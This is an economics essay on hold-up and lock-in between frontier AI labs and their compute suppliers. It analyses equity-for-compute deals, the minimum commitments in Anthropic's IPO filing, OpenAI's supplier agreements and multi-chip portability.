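# Lock-in and dependence between frontier AI labs and compute providers

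## The hold-up problem applied to buying compute

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training those models and running them for users takes very large numbers of specialised chips, along with the buildings, power and networking that keep the chips working. The industry calls all of this compute, and labs rent most of theirs. The firms that sell or lease it are called compute providers. The largest general cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are known as hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Both kinds of provider buy from chip makers. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs) to many customers, while Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium.

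Providers often invest in the labs they supply, and some also sell rival models. For example, Microsoft was initially both OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and a major investor in it, and Amazon and Google have since made deals with Anthropic. Deals that pair a supplier's investment with the lab's purchases, or in which the lab gives its supplier shares, are called equity-for-compute deals. The hold-up problem is a standard explanation in contract economics for why a buyer and a supplier might bind themselves together like this.

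### Relationship-specific investment and hold-up

Economists call an investment relationship-specific when it is worth much more with one trading partner than with any other. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the danger with a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and the capital tied up in it costs $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day, and another publisher would pay at most $3,500 to use it where it stands. The first publisher can then claim a bad year and push the rent down almost to $3,500, and the owner will accept. The $2,000 gap between the two rents is an "appropriable quasi-rent". Hold-up means using a partner's sunk, relationship-specific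 investment to demand better terms.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A publisher with no other press available will pay extra to get tomorrow's paper out, and the owner can justify the demand by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court.

Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains that many firms may compete for a contract at the start but few can compete at renewal, because the winner now has assets that fit the job and the others do not. Nobody can write a contract that foresees every disturbance in between. Williamson adds that specificity is partly a design choice, because a firm can make its product less dependent on one partner if it accepts lower performance.

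*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) clarified how ownership affects hold-up by separating two kinds of rights over an asset. A contract grants specific rights, while the owner keeps the residual rights, meaning the power to decide everything the contract leaves out. If a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies and then wants a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether it happens. In the paper's model, the two sides always reach an efficient bargain in the end because renegotiation costs nothing. Hold-up can still do harm without a visible threat or quarrel, because each side foresees how they will divide the gain and puts less than it should into work that no contract can specify.

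Much of the lab's specific investment is software. Its engineers write low-level code for the memory and instructions of one family of chips, and that code will not run well, or at all, on another family until someone rewrites it. The engineers also spend months learning one chip's quirks. The lab's data sits in one provider's cloud, and moving it takes time and money. The supplier finds a site, secures a power connection, and fills a building with chips, cooling and networking to suit one tenant. It could lease a building full of Nvidia GPUs to many other tenants, but one full of Trainium chips only to those who have written code for Trainium.

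Compute is a more specific asset for a frontier lab than for a smaller customer. The lab needs many thousands of chips working together in one place, and few sellers can offer that at short notice. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), which is about companies that sell AI products to accountants, lawyers and hospitals, classes compute as a generic asset that confers little advantage because anyone can rent it. That description is fair for customers of that size.

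Temporal specificity arises when a buyer cannot get a replacement in time, even if the product is standard. Klein and colleagues noticed that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. A book can wait a few weeks for a press anywhere in the country, but a newspaper cannot wait a day. A threat to withdraw a newspaper's press would work even if withdrawing it were illegal, since a brief stoppage costs the publisher a great deal. A lab in the middle of a training run, or with millions of people using its models, is closer to the newspaper. Even if its code could run on any GPU, it would be in trouble if its provider suddenly cut it off. Reserve capacity, long notice periods and contracts that expire on different dates help protect against this.

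Hold-up is different from market power. If a chip maker charges every customer a high price because few rivals make anything comparable, that is market power, and a lab that has yet to write any code pays as much as one that has written millions of lines. Under hold-up, a buyer's terms get worse after it commits, compared with what the same supplier offers new customers. As Klein and colleagues define the terms, an asset that moves freely between users in a market closed to new competitors earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent, while a printing press that is too costly to move creates a quasi-rent even if anyone may enter the trade.

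### A worked example

Suppose that a lab must spend 60 to fit its software to one supplier's chip, and that the work creates a joint gain of 100 for the lab and the supplier. The fitted software is worthless anywhere else. The work would leave the two better off by 40 overall, but they bargain over the 100 only after the lab has spent the 60. If they would split the 100 equally, the lab would get 50 and lose 10, so it does not invest and they miss out on the net gain of 40.

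Paying the lab in advance does not solve this, because a lab that already has the supplier's money still compares 50 with 60 when it decides whether to do the work. Payment helps only if the contract can make it conditional on the work and someone can check that the lab has done it.

Now suppose the lab spends 5 more to keep a second chip usable. This gives it an outside option, the amount it would get by leaving and taking its best alternative, of 60. The two sides then bargain only over the 40 that staying together adds. The lab gets 60 plus half of 40, which is 80, against a cost of 65, so it invests and comes out 15 ahead. The supplier also gains from the lab's ability to leave, because it gets 20 where before it got nothing. The lab never actually moves to the second chip, and it wouldn't need to spend the 5 if it could trust the supplier's promises. An outside option of 30 would have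 been just enough to cover the lab's costs.

The result depends on the assumption that the two sides split equally whatever staying adds. In some bargaining models with alternating offers, an outside option matters only when it beats what the lab would have got anyway, and then the supplier need only match it. The lab would then receive 60, which does not cover 65, so it would stay away after all. A second chip protects a lab reliably only if the alternative is good enough to repay the whole investment.

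### Four remedies

The oldest remedy is to agree on terms before anyone invests. A long contract fixes the price, and a minimum commitment, also called take-or-pay, requires the buyer to pay a set amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Economists' best test of the theory comes from coal. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities and found that the parties made longer commitments where specific investments mattered more. Because firms choose their investments and contracts together, it is hard to tell which causes which. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, partly avoided this problem by using a change the firms did not choose, the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act, and also found wide support for the theory. The average coal contract shortened from around 14 years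 in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, according to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*.

Masten and Crocker's 1985 article on natural gas is the usual reference on minimum payments. They argued that a pipeline that declines gas should pay roughly what the producer loses by selling it elsewhere, so that the pipeline declines gas only when that makes sense. For compute, this means higher minimums and longer terms for capacity that a supplier builds for one lab than for standard GPUs that it could rent to someone else next month. AI chips age much faster than coal mines, so it is more useful to compare compute contracts with each other than with coal contracts. A minimum commitment protects only the supplier, so the lab needs promises on price and delivery in return.

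Another way to discourage hold-up is to give the partner something to lose. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) calls this a hostage and argues that firms exchange hostages to support trade that depends on irreversible, specialised investment. Game theorists object that a hostage deters nobody unless its holder would carry out the threat. Shares avoid this problem because a supplier that squeezes a lab it partly owns automatically loses money on its stake. In the earlier example without the second chip, if the supplier owns a fifth of the lab, every 1 it extracts costs it 0.2 as a shareholder. An equal split between the supplier and the lab's other owners then leaves the lab with 62.5, enough to cover the 60, so it invests. Any stake above one sixth would be enough. If this is what stakes are for, suppliers should hold them mainly in labs that have to rewrite software for an unusual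 chip. Where the supplier builds for a single tenant, the lab should provide the hostage, such as a prepayment or its own shares.

Second-sourcing means keeping a second supplier available so that the first cannot dictate terms. The buyer usually pays for this, as the lab did in the example, but Farrell and Gallini showed in 1988 that a monopolist may want to invite a competitor in. Customers will not invest in the monopolist's product if they expect it to raise the price later, and a rival makes low prices believable. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, reaches a similar result for platforms that host other companies' AI agents. A platform that cannot commit to its future fees may do better by letting developers take their work elsewhere, because they will then invest more. Xie also finds that, unlike a promise on fees, a right to leave lets the platform keep adjusting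 its terms as costs change. However, the platform loses some business to rivals, and the right is worth little if no other platform will accept the developer's work. For compute, one would expect labs to pay for portability before they commit, even when the second chip is slower, and sellers of unfamiliar chips to accept that portability.

The last remedy is to own the asset. Grossman and Hart argue that this has a drawback, because whatever control one side gains the other loses, and the side that loses control has less reason to do its part well. One side should therefore own the asset only if ownership improves its work by more than it harms the other side's. A lab that follows this logic would buy or design the chips and buildings most specific to its needs, keep renting standard capacity, and leave to specialists the assets they run better.

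### The Fisher Body dispute

The most famous example of hold-up is General Motors' purchase of car bodies from Fisher Body, though economists have argued for decades over whether hold-up occurred. In Klein and colleagues' account, GM agreed in 1919 to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. The exclusive clause protected Fisher from hold-up when it invested in specialised metal-stamping machines, but exposed GM to it. Demand then shifted to closed bodies, and by 1924 more than 65 per cent of GM's cars had them. GM came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly lines. GM found this intolerable and completed a merger with Fisher in 1926.

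Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, replied that there was no hold-up. GM had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919 and bought the other 40 per cent in 1926. The 1978 article mentions the earlier stake in a footnote, but says the Fisher brothers kept control regardless. Coase thought GM bought that stake to secure its supply of bodies. Fisher's plants were not far from GM's. Coase also pointed to A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm that made car frames mainly for GM and had much equipment that suited only GM's cars. The two companies worked well together for decades without merging. Businessmen had told Coase in 1932 that contracts could usually deal with the risk, for instance by having the customer buy the special machine and leave it in the supplier's plant. A lab that owns chips in someone else's data centre would be doing the same.

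Freeland, in *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration*, concluded from primary sources that GM bought Fisher because it feared the Fisher brothers would leave and because new body plants were hard to finance. Freeland adds that the brothers did hold GM up, but only after they became its employees. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, conceded that all the Fisher plants built in 1922–24 stood beside GM's assembly plants, but still defended the original hold-up story. He argued that Fisher's threat was to refuse to build there, and that a supplier that gets what it wants by negotiating doesn't need to carry out its threat. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Klein v. Coase III*, the debate runs to thousands of pages and some of the facts are still in dispute.

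Klein's defence is reasonable, but it makes hold-up very hard to rule out. If a successful threat leaves no inefficient plant behind, the only evidence is which terms one side conceded and when. The other explanations of the GM case, worry about supply and a shortage of finance, also fit the compute trade.

### Rival explanations

Williamson warned that transaction costs can be used to explain anything after the fact. An equity-for-compute deal has at least three other possible explanations, and more than one explanation can be true at once, since the same shares may both bring in cash and serve as a hostage. One can distinguish the explanations by what else one would expect to see if each were true.

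Cloud companies may invest in labs simply because labs need capital and cloud companies have a lot of it. If so, their money, like any other investor's, should come without conditions on where the lab buys its compute, and they should matter less as investors once the lab can borrow cheaply or sell shares to the public. If hold-up is the reason, a lab with plenty of cash will still want its supplier to hold a stake, and the stake will come with protections on price, priority or delivery.

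A chip shortage could also lead any buyer to sign long contracts and pay in advance, even one with no specialised software, and lead a lab to buy from several clouds because no single one had enough. If shortage is the reason, contracts should get shorter when supply loosens. If hold-up is the reason, contracts signed at the same time should differ according to how specific the capacity is, and a lab should keep its second supplier even when the first has chips to spare. Temporal specificity makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a shortage lengthens the wait for a replacement and so makes a lab more dependent on its current supplier. Comparing contracts that different buyers signed in the same few months, some for standard GPUs and some for a supplier's own chips, would give better evidence than any trend over time.

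Suppliers may instead be financing their own demand. The supplier gives a customer the money to buy its capacity and books the purchases as revenue. If so, the investment should grow with the promised purchases, be most generous when the supplier has idle capacity, and reach customers who buy standard chips and could easily switch. Hold-up gives a supplier no reason to invest when the customer has sunk nothing and the supplier has built nothing special for it. Hold-up also gives the supplier a reason to keep its shares, because they protect the lab as a hostage only while the supplier holds them. A supplier that wanted only the sale can sell its shares once the revenue has come in.

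## What the filed contracts show about investment tied to compute

Labs and their suppliers usually keep compute contracts private, but Anthropic had to describe its own before it could sell shares to the public. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Anthropic amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November, and some figures rose between versions.

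*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits. Anthropic filed its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and a lease for chips, but not its cloud contracts with the three hyperscalers. It also redacted chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's money and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. Outsiders can therefore see how much Anthropic must pay and when it can leave, but not whether its suppliers have fixed their prices for the whole term, which would be the best single indicator of its exposure to hold-up.

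### Minimum payments and exits

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Some of the rest depends on what suppliers deliver, or is under contracts that either side can cancel.

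The minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers are firmer. Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Google minimum was up from $114.5 billion in the October filing. The minimum for Microsoft, which runs through June 2033, also rose, from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus.

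Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Microsoft delivers its capacity in blocks, and Anthropic may also cancel any block that does not arrive, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

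If these minimums exist to protect suppliers against hold-up, they should be longest where the capacity would be hardest to rent to someone else. Amazon's contract, largely for Trainium chips, lasts ten years. Google's lasts a little over seven years, and Microsoft's, for capacity based on Nvidia GPUs, lasts under seven. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, which is also for Nvidia chips and involves no equity, becomes cancellable on 90 days' notice early in 2027. Anthropic signed the three hyperscaler contracts within about six months of each other, so changes in the chip shortage are unlikely to explain all the difference in length.

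The pattern is weaker than it looks. Microsoft could rent its GPUs to many other customers, yet its term is only eight months shorter than Google's. The type of chip may matter less than how large the customer is relative to the supplier. Akamai, a much smaller cloud company, has a seven-year contract with Anthropic worth $11.6 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the contract's yearly value at 39 per cent of Akamai's revenue, compared with about 4 per cent for Google's parent company and 2 per cent for Microsoft under their own contracts. A supplier that builds so much for one buyer will want a long commitment whatever chips it installs.

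Minimum payments also move the risk of weak demand from the suppliers to the lab. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, and that it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile.

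Anthropic seems to have obtained less in return. It can cancel undelivered Microsoft capacity to avoid paying for it, but would still have to find other chips. Lichtenberg notes a warning in the prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lawyers routinely list remote risks in prospectuses, but this one would be easy to rule out if the contracts gave Anthropic firm priority.

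### Amazon's and Google's money

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). It bought $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that the lender can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced the first $5 billion of the stock purchase together with its promise to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon offered up to $20 billion more at the same time, and $15 billion of that offer remains.

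Anthropic can draw the $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as the two companies pass milestones for compute capacity. Zinner describes the milestones as Anthropic's to meet, while *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes them as deliveries by Amazon and adds that the offer expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Either way, the money becomes available as new capacity arrives and the bills for it begin, which is how a supplier would finance its own sales. This arrangement is a poor defence against hold-up because, if Amazon's deliveries are the trigger and Amazon runs late, Anthropic goes without the money as well as the chips.

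The older notes look more like ordinary finance for a young company short of money. Even in the first half of 2025, Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on compute. The $6.2 billion of notes still outstanding at the time of the public offering bear no interest and convert at about $3.37 a share, when new investors were paying $83. If Amazon has not converted the notes by maturity, Anthropic must repay them, and Amazon can choose to collect by keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, which is called a set-off. Lenders often ask for this kind of security. At anything near the current share price, Amazon would much prefer the shares to repayment.

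A 12 per cent cap on Amazon's ownership, which Amazon chose not to waive for the offering, prevents it from converting all the notes. Some notes converted in November, and the rest can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap. Amazon now holds 14.6 per cent of the outstanding shares, presumably because the contract measures the cap against a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue. Google has a similar cap of 14.99 per cent. The caps are hard to explain as part of a hostage arrangement, since a larger stake would deter hold-up better. They make more sense if Anthropic wanted the money but was wary of having one supplier as a very large owner.

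Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. According to the October filing, Anthropic could request up to $20 billion more through December 2030. But Fortune (2026) reported that Google had pledged $10 billion immediately and $30 billion when milestones were met, and Rijo also found $30 billion in the exhibits. Most likely, Google had already paid $10 billion of the $30 billion before the October filing. That would fit Lichtenberg's total of about $23 billion invested by Google before the offering, because Google had also put in roughly $3 billion in earlier years. Google then bought another $10 billion of shares at the offering, which counted towards its pledge. That leaves $10 billion still to be invested, as Zinner (2026) confirms in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

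To receive the remaining money, Anthropic must satisfy terms in certain compute agreements with third parties and meet set targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, which it says it has historically exceeded. If Anthropic misses the revenue targets, Google can defer the part of the money tied to them. An investor who wants to back only a growing company would ask for this revenue condition. But the condition weakens protection against hold-up, because it lets Google defer money when disappointing revenue has left the lab with the least cash and the weakest bargaining position. The need for capital best explains the revenue condition, while the link to compute agreements suggests that Google also wants the money to support demand for chips.

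### Broadcom's notes and the share sale

Broadcom's agreements with Anthropic are the clearest case of a supplier financing its own sales. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, leases computing equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for about $125.2 billion over five years. Under a separate agreement, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes, about a third of the total, in place of rent. Anthropic cannot take the money in cash. The notes carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. At the lower rate, a dollar of rent deferred for three years grows to about $1.31.

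A loan also gives a compute provider less reason than shares would to avoid harming a lab. If Broadcom imposed harsher terms on Anthropic and Anthropic's value fell by a tenth, Broadcom would still expect full repayment with interest. It would lose money as a lender only if Anthropic came close to default. The notes help Anthropic make its lease payments in a bad year, but a lender with no chips to lease could do that too, and would probably let Anthropic spend the money elsewhere.

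Suppliers also bought shares when Anthropic went public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that seven companies had paid $26.0 billion for non-voting stock at the public price of $83 a share. Amazon was not one of them. Google and Nvidia each paid $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron $1 billion each. TSMC, which manufactures chips for most of the industry, paid $500 million through a subsidiary.

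Much of this money fulfilled earlier promises. In July AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and AMD's November purchase covers the first half of that. Nvidia had agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $10 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors thinks Nvidia's November purchase was probably that investment. If so, at most $3.5 billion of the $26 billion was new.

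Anthropic hardly needed the suppliers' money by then. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received another $91.6 billion, before fees, from the public offering. Hold-up does not explain the purchases well either, because the buyers signed no lock-up agreement and Anthropic cannot make them keep the shares. Micron and TSMC mostly sell to chip makers rather than to Anthropic. AMD's original promise, which tied its investment to the deployment of its chips, looks like supplier-financed demand. For the others, the simplest explanation may be that they expected the shares to rise.

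### What a minority stake can deter

Amazon and Google now own enough of Anthropic that harming it would cost them money. How much this protects Anthropic depends on what they might do. Suppose a supplier owns a share *s* of a lab and extracts an amount *T* from it, for example by charging more. The lab's value falls by *T*, plus a further amount *D* if this disrupts its business. The supplier gains *T* but loses *s*(*T* + *D*) on its shares, so it comes out ahead only if *D* is less than *T*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

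If a supplier owned 12 per cent of a lab, extracting an extra dollar from it would stay profitable until doing so destroyed about $7.30 of the lab's value on top of that dollar. Amazon's exposure to Anthropic is larger because it also holds unconverted notes. On 30 September, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, including $146.2 billion of notes, which Anthropic valued at $130.5 billion. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6 per cent of Anthropic.

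| Holding | Share of Anthropic | Further damage per dollar extracted at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon at its 12% cap | 12.0% | $7.33 |
| Amazon's shares after the offering | 14.6% | $5.85 |
| Amazon with all notes converted | 23.6% | $3.24 |
| Google's shares after the offering | 13.4% | $6.46 |
| Nvidia's November purchase | 0.9% | about $109 |
| Broadcom's November purchase | 0.09% | about $1,100 |

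These percentages leave out employees' stock options and other shares that Anthropic may issue later. On the widest count, Amazon's shares and notes together come to about 19 per cent, and the figure rises to $4.21.

If Amazon could raise its prices by a tenth on the minimum purchases, which average $11 billion a year, it would collect an extra $11 billion over the ten years, ignoring interest and tax. With an exposure of 23.6 per cent, it would lose $2.6 billion of that on its holding and keep $8.4 billion. Amazon would be worse off overall only if the price rise reduced Anthropic's value by more than about another $36 billion, or around 3 per cent.

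At the offer price, Amazon's shares and notes in Anthropic were worth about $289 billion. If Amazon withheld computing capacity and Anthropic lost a tenth of its value as a result, Amazon would lose about $29 billion, more than two and a half years of minimum payments.

If a contract already fixes the price, though, a supplier that wants more needs a credible threat. A threat to cut off the lab's compute is hard to believe when the supplier owns a large stake in the lab, so the stake also gives the lab some protection against a price rise. It protects the lab much less against quieter pressure, such as slow delivery or a worse place in the queue for new chips, because these would barely reduce the value of the supplier's stake.

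Competition weakens the deterrent further, because Google sells its Gemini models to many of the companies that Anthropic wants as customers. If Google's own AI business gained more than 13.4 cents from each further dollar of damage to Anthropic, Google would no longer lose money overall from that damage. However, the hyperscalers also earn fees by reselling Anthropic's models. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a supplier that drove Anthropic's customers away would lose some of its own fees.

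Amazon and Google, whose chips require the most specialised software, hold the largest stakes, and Nvidia's is small. This pattern fits the hostage explanation, but it mainly reflects when each company invested. Google and Nvidia each paid $10 billion in November for 0.9 per cent, while Amazon's older notes, with $6.2 billion of principal at the time of the offering, carried a claim on shares worth $152.8 billion. Nobody in 2023 could have chosen the size of today's stakes. The stakes may still deter hold-up now, even if the companies agreed to them for other reasons. There is no public evidence that any supplier has used its contractual rights to put pressure on Anthropic, as Zinner also notes.

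### OpenAI's deals

OpenAI has tried several other ways of combining shares and compute, including one that lets it acquire a stake in its supplier. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrants vest in stages as OpenAI deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, provided that AMD's share price also reaches certain targets.

Hold-up is one possible explanation for AMD's warrants. OpenAI had to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and a payment that depends on deployment rewards it for doing that work. But the warrants are also a bulk discount. Amazon obtained a similar one from Cerebras, a maker of unusually large AI chips, in a preliminary agreement in March 2026. Amazon is to receive warrants for up to 2.7 million Cerebras shares, most of which depend on purchases well beyond its first lease. Amazon has plenty of capital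 and designs its own chips, so it depends little on Cerebras. Supplier-financed demand therefore seems the better explanation for AMD's warrants, even if they also make the software work worthwhile.

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed only a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. The original plan would have tied each payment to new purchases of a chip that OpenAI already used and could get from many clouds, so there was little investment specific to the relationship to protect. That plan closely fits supplier-financed demand. The later investment looks more like ordinary capital, although OpenAI will very likely spend much of it on Nvidia's chips.

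Amazon pledged $50 billion in the same round, with $15 billion to come first and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud and to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. OpenAI had little experience with Trainium and would have to do a great deal of new software work, so hold-up is more plausible here than in Nvidia's case. But OpenAI also needed an amount of money that few investors could provide, and Amazon wanted a second large customer for its chips. The announced terms fit all three explanations. The deal also affects Anthropic, because Amazon will now recover part of whatever Anthropic loses to OpenAI.

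OpenAI's deal with Cerebras, in which the lab lends to the provider, fits the hold-up theory best. Cerebras earned only $510 million in revenue in 2025 and has to build a lot of capacity for one customer. OpenAI lent it $1 billion at 6 per cent, to be repaid over three years once Cerebras has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts. If Cerebras falls too far behind schedule, OpenAI can end some or all of the contract, and Cerebras may then have to repay the loan immediately. Cerebras has also agreed not to sell certain products to some of OpenAI's named competitors.

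Cerebras needed the capital, but that alone would not explain the contract's other terms. The loan gives OpenAI something to lose if it abandons Cerebras after Cerebras has built capacity for it. The delivery deadlines and the right to early repayment protect OpenAI if Cerebras fails to meet its obligations. The limit on sales to competitors also stops Cerebras from offering the same capacity to a rival lab at a higher price.

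## What labs do to avoid depending on one supplier

### Buying from several clouds

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own scheduling software, which it calls an orchestration layer, assigns work to particular chips and clouds. Anthropic says the layer took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also says the layer lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier.

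Anthropic seems to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one, but a chip shortage would lead to much the same behaviour. Its prospectus describes a company that has always had more demand than compute, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A lab that bought from several suppliers only because of a shortage would still need software to keep all the chips busy. The clearest test will be whether Anthropic keeps a second supplier once the first has chips to spare.

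Minimum payments limit the bargaining power that Anthropic gets from the orchestration layer. If Amazon's service got worse, Anthropic could move work from Trainium to TPUs, but it would still owe Amazon those payments. Portability therefore helps mainly with purchases above the minimums and with future contracts.

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem gives some idea of how hard it is to run a model on several kinds of chip. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse, and engineers traced the problem to three overlapping bugs. Anthropic was then serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Each needed its own optimisations, although users were supposed to get the same quality from all of them.

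Two of the bugs affected only TPUs. One was a configuration mistake that occasionally made Claude produce Thai or Chinese characters in response to English prompts. The other involved the compiler, the program that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the most likely ones. Anthropic's code used 16-bit numbers for this, but the TPU compiler converted some of the calculations to 32 bits. Because of this mismatch, different steps sometimes gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token was dropped.

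Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate fault, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the fault could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

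The remaining bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. This routing mistake had little to do with the chips. But the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so engineers took longer to work out what was wrong. The worked example in the first section treated a second chip as a single payment of 5. In practice, a lab pays again whenever it changes its models or the code that serves them.

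### Why labs still rely on Nvidia

Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming GPUs, in 2007. Researchers have since written a great deal of AI software for it, so new techniques usually work on Nvidia's chips first, and most engineers already know how to use them. This advantage matters less to frontier labs than to small companies, because frontier labs can afford to write their own low-level code.

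Frontier labs also use Nvidia's chips because those are the chips they can rent quickly. SpaceX and most neoclouds rent out mainly Nvidia GPUs, and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is also for Nvidia-based capacity. A lab can therefore add several cloud suppliers and still depend on the same chip maker. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's chips will peak in 2027 and that chips supplied by Broadcom will make up more than 70 per cent by the end of the decade.

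*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) looked for dependencies like this across the industry. The researchers began with 36 model developers and searched Google for news of each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022. A language model read more than 13,000 documents and recorded who supplied, funded or worked with whom. After filtering, the map contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could not check four others, and one had the wrong status.

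The most concentrated part of the map is chips and computing. It includes 740 companies, but the links are as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally, compared with 28 for models and 38 for data. Nvidia connects more separate groups of companies than any other company in this part of the map. It has 165 links outside its own group, while AMD has 48 and Microsoft and Google have 46 each. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks furthest upstream.

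However, the map counts reported relationships without weighting them by the money involved, so a small pilot project can count for as much as a $100 billion contract. Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration has been rising since the end of 2023, but one of their three measures, the equivalent number of equal companies, rose too, which would normally suggest falling concentration. The study is good evidence that a great many companies deal with Nvidia. That may point to market power, but a count of links can't show how exposed those companies are to hold-up.

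### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic has a contract to rent data centre capacity from SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX rents out capacity that its own Grok models are not yet using. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes the deal as a way for Musk to earn money from unused compute and for Anthropic to reduce a severe shortage.

Under terms SpaceX published in June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. After three months, either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. By October the companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can cancel during new initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*,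 calculates that one agreement could end by early April and the other by the end of May.

SpaceX asked for a short-term deal with Anthropic because it might need the compute back. Musk said the companies might renew the deal at a higher, lower or unchanged price, or let it end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

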